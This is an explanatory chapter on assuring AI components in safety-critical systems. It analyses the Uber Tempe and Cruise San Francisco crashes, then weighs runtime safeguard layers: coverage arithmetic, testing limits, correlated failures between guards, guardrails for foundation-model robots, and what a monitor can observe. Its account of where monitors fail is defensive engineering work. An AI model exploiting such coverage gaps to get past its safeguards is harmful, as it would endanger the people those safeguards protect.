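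A 2026 report to the FAA by Paul, Prince and colleagues, from the GE companies, develops a method for arguing that learned components are safe. It applies the method to a more demanding function, an AI-assisted system that aligns an aircraft with the runway. In September, AVweb reported demonstrations in Cologne of AI for cockpits, safety and certification. ASTM still lists the 2021 edition of F3269 as active, so designers of such systems have a detailed standard for the run-time assurance layer but are still waiting for one for the network.

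## The Uber and Cruise crashes: safeguards switched off, and a safeguard that caused harm

A run-time assurance layer of the kind ASTM describes protects people only if it is switched on and its recovery function leaves them safer than before. Two crashes show what can happen when one of these conditions fails. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its factory-fitted emergency braking was off. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her 6 metres while pulling over to a place that was meant to be safer.

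The Tempe crash is better documented than the San Francisco one. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated it, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a second-by-second record. For the San Francisco crash, Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned, a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent and a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel of what Cruise told regulators. Neither examines Cruise's wider safety processes. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients also included General Motors (GM), Cruise's owner, and that the firm's report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the two reports into one timeline and drew the engineering lessons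 they had left out.

### Detection without a usable prediction

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own automated driving system, which used radar, cameras and lidar (laser ranging). An operator supervised from the driver's seat. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h at night when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
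|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternating with unknown | Stationary, or along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
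| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Audible alert, plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

The Uber car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h. Its sensors had detected her in plenty of time, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and predicted her path from scratch. A continuous record would have shown something moving steadily towards the car's lane. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

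NTSB accepts that a system under development will misclassify objects. Uber's software specification also made no provision for jaywalkers, which is harder to excuse because Uber knew about the hazard. The company trained its operators with motorised dummies that crossed the road like jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. PAS 8800's rules on passing results between activities should now prevent this kind of gap between operator training and the software specification.

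### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required the car to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, or to increase its braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber expected the operator to take over during this delay, but the system did not alert the operator that the delay had begun.

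If the hazard remained after that second, the system braked up to its limits only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

Uber reasonably wanted to avoid braking hard for hazards that did not exist, which is the same problem as SMIRK's ghost braking. In 25 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, although NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking. But fear of false alarms is a poor reason to withhold hard braking after the system has spent a second checking and the hazard is still there.

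The limits also determined which collisions the software treated as unavoidable. When suppression began, the car was moving at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. From that speed, its braking distance was:

- 27 metres at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared;
- 21 metres at 9 metres per second squared, which the police determined the car could achieve on that road.

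Full braking at that moment could therefore have stopped the car just in time. If the brakes took a fifth of a second to act, the car would have hit her at a little over 20 km/h. Uber's software could not have reached its braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, because building up to it would have taken 1.4 seconds and only 1.2 remained. Removing the one-second delay, which has had most of the attention, would have achieved little without changing the other limits.

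### Why the factory braking was off

The Volvo came with a system called City Safety, which warned the driver about pedestrians and cyclists ahead and braked if the driver did not respond. It worked whenever a person drove the car, but switched off automatically when Uber's unproven system took control.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. City Safety would have warned the operator 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations, this slowed the car enough for the pedestrian to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 16 km/h. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. The car was also travelling at about the highest speed at which City Safety could respond to pedestrians. However, the British organisation Thatcham Research also recreated the crash on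 a closed course, using a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. City Safety would therefore probably have at least made the impact much less severe.

According to the NTSB, Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for switching off City Safety. Its radar used the same frequencies as the radar in Uber's system, so each system could misinterpret the other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for choosing between braking commands from City Safety and from Uber's software. F3269 handles this second problem with a switch that connects one source of commands at a time.

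These were real conflicts, and leaving both systems on might have created new hazards. But Uber resolved them by disabling City Safety's warning and braking functions "without replacing their full capabilities", according to the NTSB. In a hazard analysis of this change, engineers would have asked which dangers City Safety covered and what would cover them now. Uber's own emergency braking was no substitute, since it was weaker and the software did not apply it in the worst cases. The group that ran the tests had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

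Uber had resolved these conflicts by the time it resumed road tests in December 2018, nine months after the crash. It had moved its radars to a different frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system had priority in which circumstances, and City Safety then stayed on. An independent safeguard protects people only if the team resolves such conflicts before the AI component takes control. Until then, the team can keep the car off public roads or drive it much more slowly.

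### The operator as the last safeguard

Each of Uber's decisions left more for the operator to do. The table lists each decision with the engineering activity that should have caught the problem.

| Decision | Activity | What the operator had to make up for |
|---|---|---|
| Make no provision for jaywalkers | Specification | Wrong predictions of where people would walk |
| Suppress emergency braking, and never brake hard just to soften an impact | Specification | Late or missing braking |
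| Switch off City Safety | Architecture, and hazard analysis of the change | The loss of independent braking |
| Reduce the crew from two to one | Hazard analysis | The loss of a second pair of eyes |
| Rarely review video from inside the car | V and V | Nothing, since this was the check on the operator |

The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start braking or steering, and names the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blames Uber for failing to plan for "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop watching a system that rarely fails.

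Uber had evidence that this safeguard was unreliable. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its infrequent video checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The company fired nine and retrained nine, but in autumn 2017 it removed the second crew member, whose main task was logging events, after introducing a tablet that made logging easier. The NTSB considers the second operator a layer of protection as well, partly because a colleague in the next seat reminds the driver to watch the road.

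The safeguards also depended on each other. City Safety's warning would have sounded about a second and a half before the operator looked up. By switching City Safety off, Uber lost a second means of braking and an alarm that might have prompted the operator to intervene in time. The only alert she received came a fifth of a second before impact.

### What changed after Tempe

Uber stopped suppressing emergency braking and let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash. It also let braking build up four times as fast, and had the software keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed and account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the September 2018 software started braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact.

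Uber told investigators that removing the suppression had not increased false emergency braking. This weakens the original argument for the suppression, but only at low speeds, because Uber was by then testing at no more than 40 km/h. Uber also put two people in each car again, installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds, and created a safety department independent of the development and testing teams.

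Regulators changed less. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, require safety assessments from developers and check whether their safeguards are adequate. It also wanted Arizona to approve tests only after experts had reviewed a plan for handling crashes and inattentive operators, but found in November 2019 that the state had done nothing to develop such a process. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. These reports can reveal a missing safeguard only after a crash, whereas the review NTSB proposed could reveal it before testing starts.

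### San Francisco: a car that stopped and moved again

Cruise's car had nobody on board. On the evening of 2 October 2023 it was crossing an intersection beside a Nissan with a human driver. A pedestrian had walked across the Cruise car's lane against the signal and stopped in front of the Nissan. The following times are relative to the moment the Cruise car hit her:

1. At −2.9 seconds, the Nissan hits her.
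2. At −0.78 seconds, she lands in the Cruise car's lane. The car is then about 6.5 metres from the point where it will hit her.
3. At −0.25 seconds, the Cruise car's software commands braking and steering because it detects occupied space, not because it recognises a person.
4. At 0 seconds, the car hits her at 30 km/h. The collision detector registers an impact but places it on the side of the car.
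5. At 1.78 seconds, the car comes to a stop with her underneath.
6. At 1.83 seconds, it starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 12 km/h.
7. At 5.8 seconds, it enters a degraded mode because one rear wheel has not turned as far as the others.
8. At 8.8 seconds, it stops for good.

Exponent concludes that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that a braking command at −0.78 seconds would have avoided contact. Koopman also criticises the car's acceleration while she was still crossing its lane. The dragging had a different cause from the first impact, because it resulted from the response the software selected after the collision.

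### Choosing the wrong recovery

After a collision, the software estimated its severity and chose a response, such as an emergency stop or a less drastic "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road. The choice depended partly on what the car had hit and on which side.

When deciding how to respond to a collision, Cruise's software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable person, so its failure to classify the pedestrian made no difference. Its method for locating the impact was less cautious. The detector used the object's tracked position just before the collision, but the pedestrian was so low and close that the relevant lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact and directed the car to pull over. A more cautious rule would have treated any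 impact of uncertain position as frontal.

The architecture made this error likely. A car that is tracking a pedestrian accurately will usually avoid hitting them, so a collision response is needed most when tracking has failed, but Cruise made the response depend on tracking. For about two seconds before the impact, the car had been losing and regaining track of the pedestrian. This was a common-cause failure, because the software failed to recognise her and then chose the wrong recovery due to the same poor view.

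A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position. With a correct map, the car would presumably have stayed where it was. Koopman argues that map errors are inevitable and that a system has to be safe despite them.

The safeguard that ended the dragging was designed to find faults in the car by comparing the rotation of its wheels, not to detect pedestrians. It reacted because the pedestrian's body was obstructing a wheel. Without it, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres. Like the voltage monitor on a battery, it measured something physical and did not rely on the perception software understanding the scene. But it acted only after the car had dragged her for 4 seconds, and the car took another 3 seconds to stop because, as Koopman notes, the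 stopping mode it triggered slows the car gradually.

### Pulling over as a hazard

The manoeuvre was meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman objects that the name is too strong, because the definition does not require the risk to be minimal. A car stopped in a traffic lane may be safer at the kerb, but not if it drags someone on the way there. Analysing only the stopped state will not reveal this danger, because it arises while the car is moving to that state.

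Staying put also has risks. Another car may hit the stopped car, and stranded robotaxis had repeatedly blocked traffic and emergency services in San Francisco. Koopman suspects that criticism of these incidents influenced the design. A hazard analysis therefore has to compare the risks of pulling over with those of staying put. If analysts had applied the IET's guideword "too early" to pulling over, they could have found the case in which the car moves before anybody knows where the injured person is.

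The comparison should account for how unequal the harms are. Suppose dragging someone is a thousand times worse than blocking a lane for a few minutes. Moving then makes sense only if the chance that someone is under the car is less than one in a thousand. The available evidence can hardly support an estimate that low just after the car has hit an unidentified object that it treats as a person. Cruise evidently understood part of this, because it reserved the emergency stop for more serious collisions, but the design did not allow enough for misjudging a collision's severity.

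Such an analysis should produce a requirement. Koopman proposes that a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone underneath it, and that it should briefly wait for remote staff. The Cruise car waited only a twentieth of a second before moving. Cruise's remote assistants connected to it within 5 seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already dragging the pedestrian.

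A human check would need its own specification. Remote staff first described the accident as a minor collision, although one recalled seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing bumps. The left wide-angle camera showed her legs throughout. The specification would therefore have to state which camera views the remote assistant must examine before letting the car move, and what the car does if the connection fails.

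Testing the software against its specification would probably not have exposed the problem. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. According to Quinn Emanuel, an engineer preparing for a meeting with NHTSA planned to explain that the car was designed to pull over after a minor collision. Validation needed to check whether that response was right when someone might be under the car.

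Cruise had recorded no earlier pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, so ordinary driving could not answer this question, but a test with a dummy lying in front of the car could have. Some employees called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash an "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence with the Nissan is indeed unlikely, but a test engineer doesn't have to foresee it to include a person low on the ground in a test, because people also fall.

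### The recall and the regulators

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether the company should ground its fleet until it had a fix. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and its chief operating officer decided not to, and Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case". On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because, the department said, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise then paused driverless operation everywhere and recalled 950 automated driving systems.

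The recall notice identifies a safeguard, the collision detection subsystem, as the defect. According to the notice, the subsystem could make a car pull over "instead of remaining stationary", particularly after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. Cruise developed an update that would have kept the car still in the 2 October crash, and promised to install it before driving without operators again. The update needs the same scrutiny as the original manoeuvre, because a car that stays still more often will also block traffic more often.

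Most of the other consequences concerned how Cruise had dealt with regulators. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. California's Public Utilities Commission ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be sanctioned for withholding information. In January 2024 Cruise offered to pay $75,000 and to give the commission more data on collisions and minimal risk conditions. The data could be more useful than the payment, because a regulator that knows how often and where cars perform these manoeuvres can ask about a dangerous one before it injures someone.

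## Arguments for and against a separate safeguarding layer

The Uber car had a separate safeguard that Uber had switched off, and the Cruise car had one that chose the wrong manoeuvre. Neither crash settles whether a safeguard should be a separate layer outside the AI component, with its own requirements and evidence. Supporters say a separate layer lets engineers concentrate their evidence on something simple, lets developers change the AI component without repeating all the work, and makes it clear who is responsible for safety. Each claim has some merit, but they depend on conditions that are harder to meet than they look.

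The debate has spread well beyond traditional safety engineering, and many newcomers call runtime safeguards "guardrails". Around the start of 2025, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York published a white paper on guardrails, which it called "a growing trend" in discussions of AI risk.

### Evidence about something simple

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue for concentrating evidence on a simple part of the system. In what they call the "dependability" approach, engineers trust the AI component as little as possible and surround it with guards, their word for runtime safeguards. In the "trustworthiness" approach, developers try to assure the AI component itself through training, fine-tuning and examination. Bloomfield and Rushby see a spectrum between the two and work mostly near the dependability end.

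Their starting point is how little testing can show. For driverless cars, they first consider a target of no more than one death per billion miles, about a tenth of the American rate for human drivers, and put this at around 10⁻⁷ per hour. (At the 30 mph they assume, it is nearer 3 × 10⁻⁸.) They then argue that the public may demand far more, perhaps cars that are 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. But even the first target is very hard to demonstrate. By the usual formula for failure-free testing, supporting 10⁻⁷ per hour at 95% confidence takes

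T = ln 20 / 10⁻⁷ ≈ 3 × 10⁷ hours

without a single failure. That is about 3,400 years for one car, or 3.4 years for a thousand cars driving day and night with software that nobody changes.

Bloomfield and Rushby also use a simpler rule. If a system has run for n hours without failure, and engineers know nothing else about it, it has about an even chance of running for another n hours without failure. But engineers often know more. If they understand a component well enough to be 95% confident that it contains no faults, n failure-free hours make another 10n likely. They can also gather the evidence in stages. An aircraft type may need 10⁹ safe hours over its lifetime but only 10⁵ in its first year, for which 10⁴ hours of testing are enough. Operation in the first year then provides evidence for the second.

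Engineers can have that kind of prior confidence in a speed limiter. Bloomfield and Rushby don't think engineers can have it in a neural network, because nobody understands in enough detail how the network works. This is probably the best argument for a separate layer, but it holds only if the safeguard is easier to understand than the AI component, not just smaller.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) recommends guards where a result is difficult to construct but simpler to check, which is true of only some tasks. For example, a nuclear reactor's protection system needs only a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity to tell whether the reactor is within safe limits, not a detailed model of the core.

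Bloomfield and Rushby say in the same paper that accidents of modern aircraft have all come from safety requirements that did not deal with the hazards, and none from a failure to verify the system against those requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements did not deal with a fault in a single sensor. This weakens the argument for a separate layer, which mainly helps with verification, something aviation already does well. Supporters can fairly reply that verification works well only for conventional components, and that a guard gives engineers a conventional component to verify. But engineers still have to find the right limits for the guard to enforce.

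### The arithmetic of a safeguard

A short calculation shows how much a layer can achieve. Suppose the AI component produces d unsafe outputs per hour. The safeguard can detect a share c of them in principle, which is its coverage, and it fails with probability q when it should act. All the undetectable outputs get through, and so does a fraction q of the rest. The rate of hazardous events is therefore

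h = d[(1 − c) + cq].

For example, an AI component might produce one unsafe output in 10,000 hours (d = 0.0001), and its safeguard might fail on one demand in 200 (q = 0.005). That value of q is within the SIL 2 band for low-demand use.

| Coverage c | Undetectable outputs per hour | Safeguard failures per hour | Total h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.99 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
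| 0.9 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.05 × 10⁻⁵ |

Reducing coverage from 100% to 99% triples the hazard rate, and reducing it to 90% multiplies the rate by 21. At 90% coverage, replacing the safeguard with one that never failed would lower the rate only from 1.05 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵. Gaps in coverage and safeguard failures contribute equally to the rate when c = 1/(1 + q), or about 99.5%. Below that level, a team gains more from identifying what its safeguard can't detect than from buying more reliable hardware.

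The formula is also easy to misuse, because q must be the probability that the safeguard fails given that the AI component has just failed. Suppose a scanner fails on 0.3% of demands in clean air and 20% in dust, and the air is dusty 1% of the time. Tests at random times would give a q of about 0.005. But if half of the AI component's unsafe outputs occur in dust, the scanner will fail about 10% of the times it is needed. Even with full coverage, the hazard rate is then 10⁻⁵ per hour, twenty times the figure in the table.

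Engineers therefore cannot work out how often two systems will fail together just by multiplying their failure rates. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would together fail once in 100 million if their failures were independent, but Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate that independence. Some situations are hard to interpret, and all the systems may get them wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give the Cruise crash as an example, and doubt that any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the car's wheels. Engineers can still justify modest confidence in independence and look for signs that it is missing.

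### Does a layer reduce testing?

Dividing the problem between the AI component and a safeguard doesn't by itself reduce the amount of testing. To get from 10⁻⁴ unsafe outputs per hour to 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour, the safeguard must stop all but one in 1,000 unsafe outputs. To show this at 95% confidence by testing alone, it must stop about 3,000 genuine unsafe outputs without missing any. The AI component produces one every 10,000 hours on average, so collecting 3,000 takes 3 × 10⁷ hours, the same time needed to test the complete system.

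A separate layer saves work only if engineers have another source of evidence. For a voltage monitor, they can argue from cell chemistry that every dangerous overcharge will exceed a certain voltage. When they have no such argument, they can deliberately create unsafe outputs, and producing 3,000 might take a few weeks. But this evidence is useful only to the extent that the created failures resemble real ones. The developers of SMIRK, the pedestrian braking system, would have learned little about their safeguard if they had tested it only on the human figures they used in training.

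Bloomfield and Rushby add that even modest statistical claims are hard to support, because the tests have to be a random sample of real use, the test equipment has to reproduce the real environment, and somebody has to judge every result correctly.

### Changing the AI component

Robot developers have a particular interest in being able to change the AI component, because many robots now use foundation models, which developers replace often. Foundation models are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. In robots, they may recognise objects, plan a sequence of actions or issue motor commands directly.

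*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that such robots need safeguards that engineers can verify and update independently of the model. In the proposed architecture, monitors assess risk throughout the robot's software. A "decision gate" then rejects unsuitable plans, and an "action gate" limits the commands that reach the motors. No command can bypass the safeguarding layer, which shares no parameters or training objectives with the model it guards.

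Kim and colleagues argue that robots need several specialised safeguards outside the model. Safety training improves a model's typical behaviour, but if the training fails, nothing stops the bad command. A physical limiter stops some bad commands, but it can't detect that handing somebody a knife might be dangerous. A language model may recognise that danger but react too slowly to prevent a collision.

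The argument is convincing about the need for some external limit, but weaker about the need for this whole architecture. Kim and colleagues illustrate the architecture with invented examples and report no experiment comparing it with the alternatives.

The claim about updates also needs qualifying because, as the IET group warned, a worse model places more demands on the same safeguard. With d = 0.0001 and full coverage, the safeguard has to act 0.88 times in a year of continuous operation. Doubling d raises this to 1.75, which exceeds IEC 61508's low-demand limit of once a year, so the team then has to use the per-hour measure for the safeguard.

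When demands on a safeguard are rare, it may be broken for months before anyone notices, so the important measure is the chance that it is broken when needed. If demands come every few hours, however, an accident is likely soon after the safeguard breaks, and periodic inspections may come too late to prevent it.

A new model may also fail in different ways, so coverage can change too. This could be a problem for Kim and colleagues' suggestion that the robot's planner could learn not to propose actions that the gates would reject. Suppose coverage is 99%, and training removes nine-tenths of the unsafe outputs that the safeguard can detect but none of the others. Unsafe outputs then fall by 89%, but coverage drops to 91%, so the hazard rate falls by only 30%, from 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. A team that judged the new model by how rarely the safeguard intervened would think it much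 safer than it was.

A separate layer can still save a lot of repeated work, because the team needn't retest the scanner's electronics or the brakes after every update. But the team needs to estimate d again and check that the safeguard can detect the kinds of unsafe output the updated component produces.

### Who is responsible

A more practical argument for a separate layer is that it should help safety engineers provide evidence that they are using AI responsibly. Ryan, Porter and colleagues point out in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* that regulation increasingly requires this evidence. One team writes the layer's requirements, another part of the company can audit it, and a log can record every intervention. Kim and colleagues similarly want a clear boundary between the component that proposes an action and the one that approves it.

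That boundary determines who enforces a limit, but not who chooses it or who is responsible for the safety of the whole system. Suppose an update doubles d and an accident follows. The AI team may have met its accuracy target and the safeguard team its target for q, while neither was responsible for the hazard rate, which is the product of d and q. Someone has to be responsible for that rate, and in most companies it would have to be whoever is in charge of the hazard analysis for the complete system.

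Clear ownership of a safeguard also doesn't help if someone else can remove it. Volvo was responsible for designing City Safety, but Uber decided whether it was on.

### Controls outside and inside the model

A separate safeguarding layer can do more when the danger can be described without doing the AI component's job. Bloomfield and Rushby's clearest example of an external control is a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system tracks the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. This protection works however unpredictably the AI component behaves, but it doesn't prevent collisions with other aircraft inside the block or protect people below if the drone falls.

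A separate safeguarding layer helps less in some medical applications. Suppose an AI component recommends doses of a drug to raise blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Simple external rules can reject doses above a maximum and sudden jumps in dose, so they will catch gross errors such as a misplaced decimal point. They won't catch a dose that is within the limits but wrong for the patient, because working out the right dose would require a checker to do the same job as the AI component. Developers therefore have to reduce such errors inside the model, through its training data and objectives, and the hospital has to give a clinician enough information to disagree with its recommendations.

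Internal controls can't replace external ones where a simple limit is available. Bloomfield and Rushby compare relying on adjustments to the AI model to "the fox guarding the henhouse", because training offers no independent check on whether it worked.

Driverless cars are difficult because even the safeguard usually has to perceive its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby compare several architectures, including these:

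| Arrangement | What the safeguard relies on | Can engineers assure the whole? |
|---|---|---|
| AI component alone | There is no safeguard | No |
| Conventional backup with its own sensors | Simple measurements | Yes, if its coverage and interventions are good enough |
| Conventional check on the AI component's actions | The AI component's picture of the surroundings | No, because the picture may be wrong |
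| The same check, with a picture from two different AI perception systems | A combined picture | Weakly |
| The same check and combined picture, with a conventional backup as well | Both | Yes, and the backup should have to act less often |

A check on actions can work perfectly and still approve driving into a pedestrian who is missing from the system's model of its surroundings. A conventional backup avoids this problem but is crude. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing emergency braking systems helped to some extent when a car was about to run into the one ahead, but did nothing to prevent side-on crashes at junctions. They also cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, only some of which a forward-looking braking system addresses.

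### When one model guards another

One way to improve on a crude backup is to use a second AI model as the safeguard, which may well catch errors that simple rules miss. But Kim and colleagues concede that foundation models from different developers can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods. They call for ways to measure this dependence between models, which an architecture diagram can't show.

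Safeguards can also fail together even if they don't share a model. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose map is out of date. Its planner proposes a shortcut to a pallet. A check on the instruction's meaning passes the shortcut because moving to a pallet is harmless, and the motor controller passes it because the path is clear on the map. Both checks work as intended, but the robot drives into an obstacle missing from the map.

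A further check proposed by Or tests whether the information is reliable enough to act on. In Or's example, a robot moving at 1.2 metres per second needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a 0.2-metre margin. If something blocks the sensors' view and the robot can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear space, the safeguard should refuse the command even if the planner's confidence is very high. The case for this kind of product deserves some caution because Or runs STATE16, a company whose name is on the paper, but the example is sound. It shows why two safeguards with the same input should not count as two independent chances to catch an error.

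### What a safeguard can observe and stop

Some limits apply to every safeguard, however well built. Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, work them out formally for AI systems that use messages and tools. In their running example, an app helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The app checks her form and records that the form is ready. Oma then edits the form, but no service reports the edit to the safeguard. If the app now tries to mark the earlier draft as ready, the safeguard has exactly the same information as if she had not made the edit.

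A safeguard has to make the same decision in situations that look the same to it. Alglave and Cousot call a safeguard "sound" if it never accepts an unacceptable action. Let R be the set of situations that might arise, let obs(w) be what the safeguard observes in situation w, and let A(w) mean that the action is acceptable there. The most permissive sound safeguard follows this rule:

accept observation o only if A(w) holds for every w in R with obs(w) = o.

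In Oma's case, the safeguard must reject the request even when she hasn't edited anything, because it can't tell whether she has. More computing wouldn't help. The safeguard needs another source that reports edits. In general, a safeguard can accept every acceptable action and reject every unacceptable one only if it can tell apart every pair of situations that call for different decisions.

The invented warehouse truck has the same problem in two ways. Its scanner can't distinguish a pallet from a person, so the speed cap has to slow the truck for both. It also can't distinguish an empty aisle from one where somebody is leaning out of a rack above the scanner's plane, so a sound safeguard would never let the truck travel at full speed there. The designers allow full speed anyway, and the people this fails to protect are part of the 1 − c in the formula. A second scanner at chest height would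 distinguish the empty aisle from the occupied one, improving both safety and speed.

Alglave and Cousot also prove that adding situations to R can make the safeguard accept less but never more. As a result, a more thorough hazard analysis may make the system more restrictive unless the designers also add sensors. They also prove that deciding whether a given number of information sources can be enough is NP-complete. Finding the smallest sufficient set is therefore NP-hard, and no known method is fast for every large case. For a truck with five candidate sensors, engineers can try all 32 combinations. Listing the situations will be harder, because the guarantee doesn't cover any reachable situation that they leave out.

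The safeguard in this account can only suppress actions the system controls. It can't prevent Oma from editing her form or a pedestrian from stepping into the road. Alglave and Cousot therefore distinguish guaranteeing that the system takes only permitted actions from guaranteeing that the world stays in a safe state. Suppression is often enough for software that sends forms, but a moving car needs a safeguard that can act, such as the recovery function in run-time assurance, and that action can also be dangerous. Suppressing the Cruise car's pull-over manoeuvre would have prevented the dragging, but it could not have stopped the car before the first impact.

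### The cost of needless interventions

The hazard-rate formula leaves out the harm that a safeguard causes by acting when it shouldn't. If it intervenes needlessly f times per hour, and each needless intervention causes harm with probability r, the total becomes

h = d[(1 − c) + cq] + fr.

Suppose a truck stops needlessly once every 1,000 hours, and in one of every 1,000 such stops another truck runs into it and somebody is injured. That adds 10⁻⁶ per hour, twice the remaining hazard from the AI component in the best row of the earlier table. A team that left out these collisions would report a third of the true rate.

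The extra term also shows when greater sensitivity is worthwhile. Raising coverage from 0.9 to 0.99 removes about 9 × 10⁻⁶ hazardous events per hour. If r is one in 1,000 and the harms are equally severe, that justifies up to nine extra needless stops per 1,000 hours. Raising coverage from 0.99 to 1 removes only about 10⁻⁶ hazardous events per hour, so it would be a mistake if it added more than one needless stop per 1,000 hours.

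Needless interventions also waste time and money, and people may respond by weakening the safeguard. Uber suppressed emergency braking partly to avoid needless braking. A factory manager who loses an hour's production every day to false alarms will be tempted to widen the safeguard's limits, and the change may not go through another hazard analysis.

Several safeguards in a row can make this worse. Kim and colleagues describe a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. If the decision gate has a fixed rule against hot objects near children, it rejects the plan and the robot stops, still holding the pan. They propose that the decision gate first check whether the action gate can keep the robot at least 1 metre from the child, instead of the 0.3 metres needed to avoid a collision. The robot could then slow down, take another route and put the pan down safely.

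This is better than freezing, but the two gates now depend on each other. Engineers can no longer verify the decision gate without knowing what the action gate can do. A team has to decide how to trade off independence against sensible behaviour.

### Several layers instead of one

Bloomfield and Rushby favour defence in depth, in which several different layers protect against the same danger, rather than reliance on one perfect guard. They take nuclear power as a model. A control system runs the plant efficiently. If the plant drifts towards unsafe conditions, a limitation system brings it back while keeping it running. If that fails, a shutdown system with much stronger assurance stops the plant.

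The limitation system is useful even though the final safety claim doesn't depend on it. Suppose a similar middle layer handles nine out of ten unsafe outputs from the AI component that produced 1.75 demands a year. The last safeguard would then have to act only about 0.18 times a year, which is well within low-demand use. The middle layer could itself contain AI, because the team needs to show only that the layer reduces demands to a tolerable level. That is much easier to support than a claimed failure rate of one in ten million hours.

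In Bloomfield and Rushby's driving example, the main system identifies a cardboard box ahead and would drive over it. The emergency backup can't identify the box and would brake hard at the last moment. A middle layer that also can't identify the box could change lanes early, so the backup never has to act.

The hazard rate may fall by less than a factor of ten, because the outputs that pass the middle layer are likely to be the most difficult ones, and the last safeguard may fail on more of them than its average q suggests. Each layer also introduces hazards of its own. For example, a car that changes lanes to avoid an empty box could hit a motorcycle.

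Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest several simple backups, each for a narrow set of conditions. Radar with emergency braking might suit slow traffic, while longer-range cameras with gentler slowing might suit a motorway. This should reduce both false alarms and late interventions. The car then needs a detector to recognise which conditions it is in, and a mistake could select the wrong backup. They think the detector's task is fairly simple, but they leave it to others to show that engineers can assure the detector.

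### Putting each control where it works best

The alternatives so far concern how to arrange runtime safeguards. In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) questions whether a given control should operate at runtime at all. For AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, Koch proposes assigning each control to the place best suited to enforce it: the organisation's rules, the system's design, a check at runtime, or later audit or monitoring.

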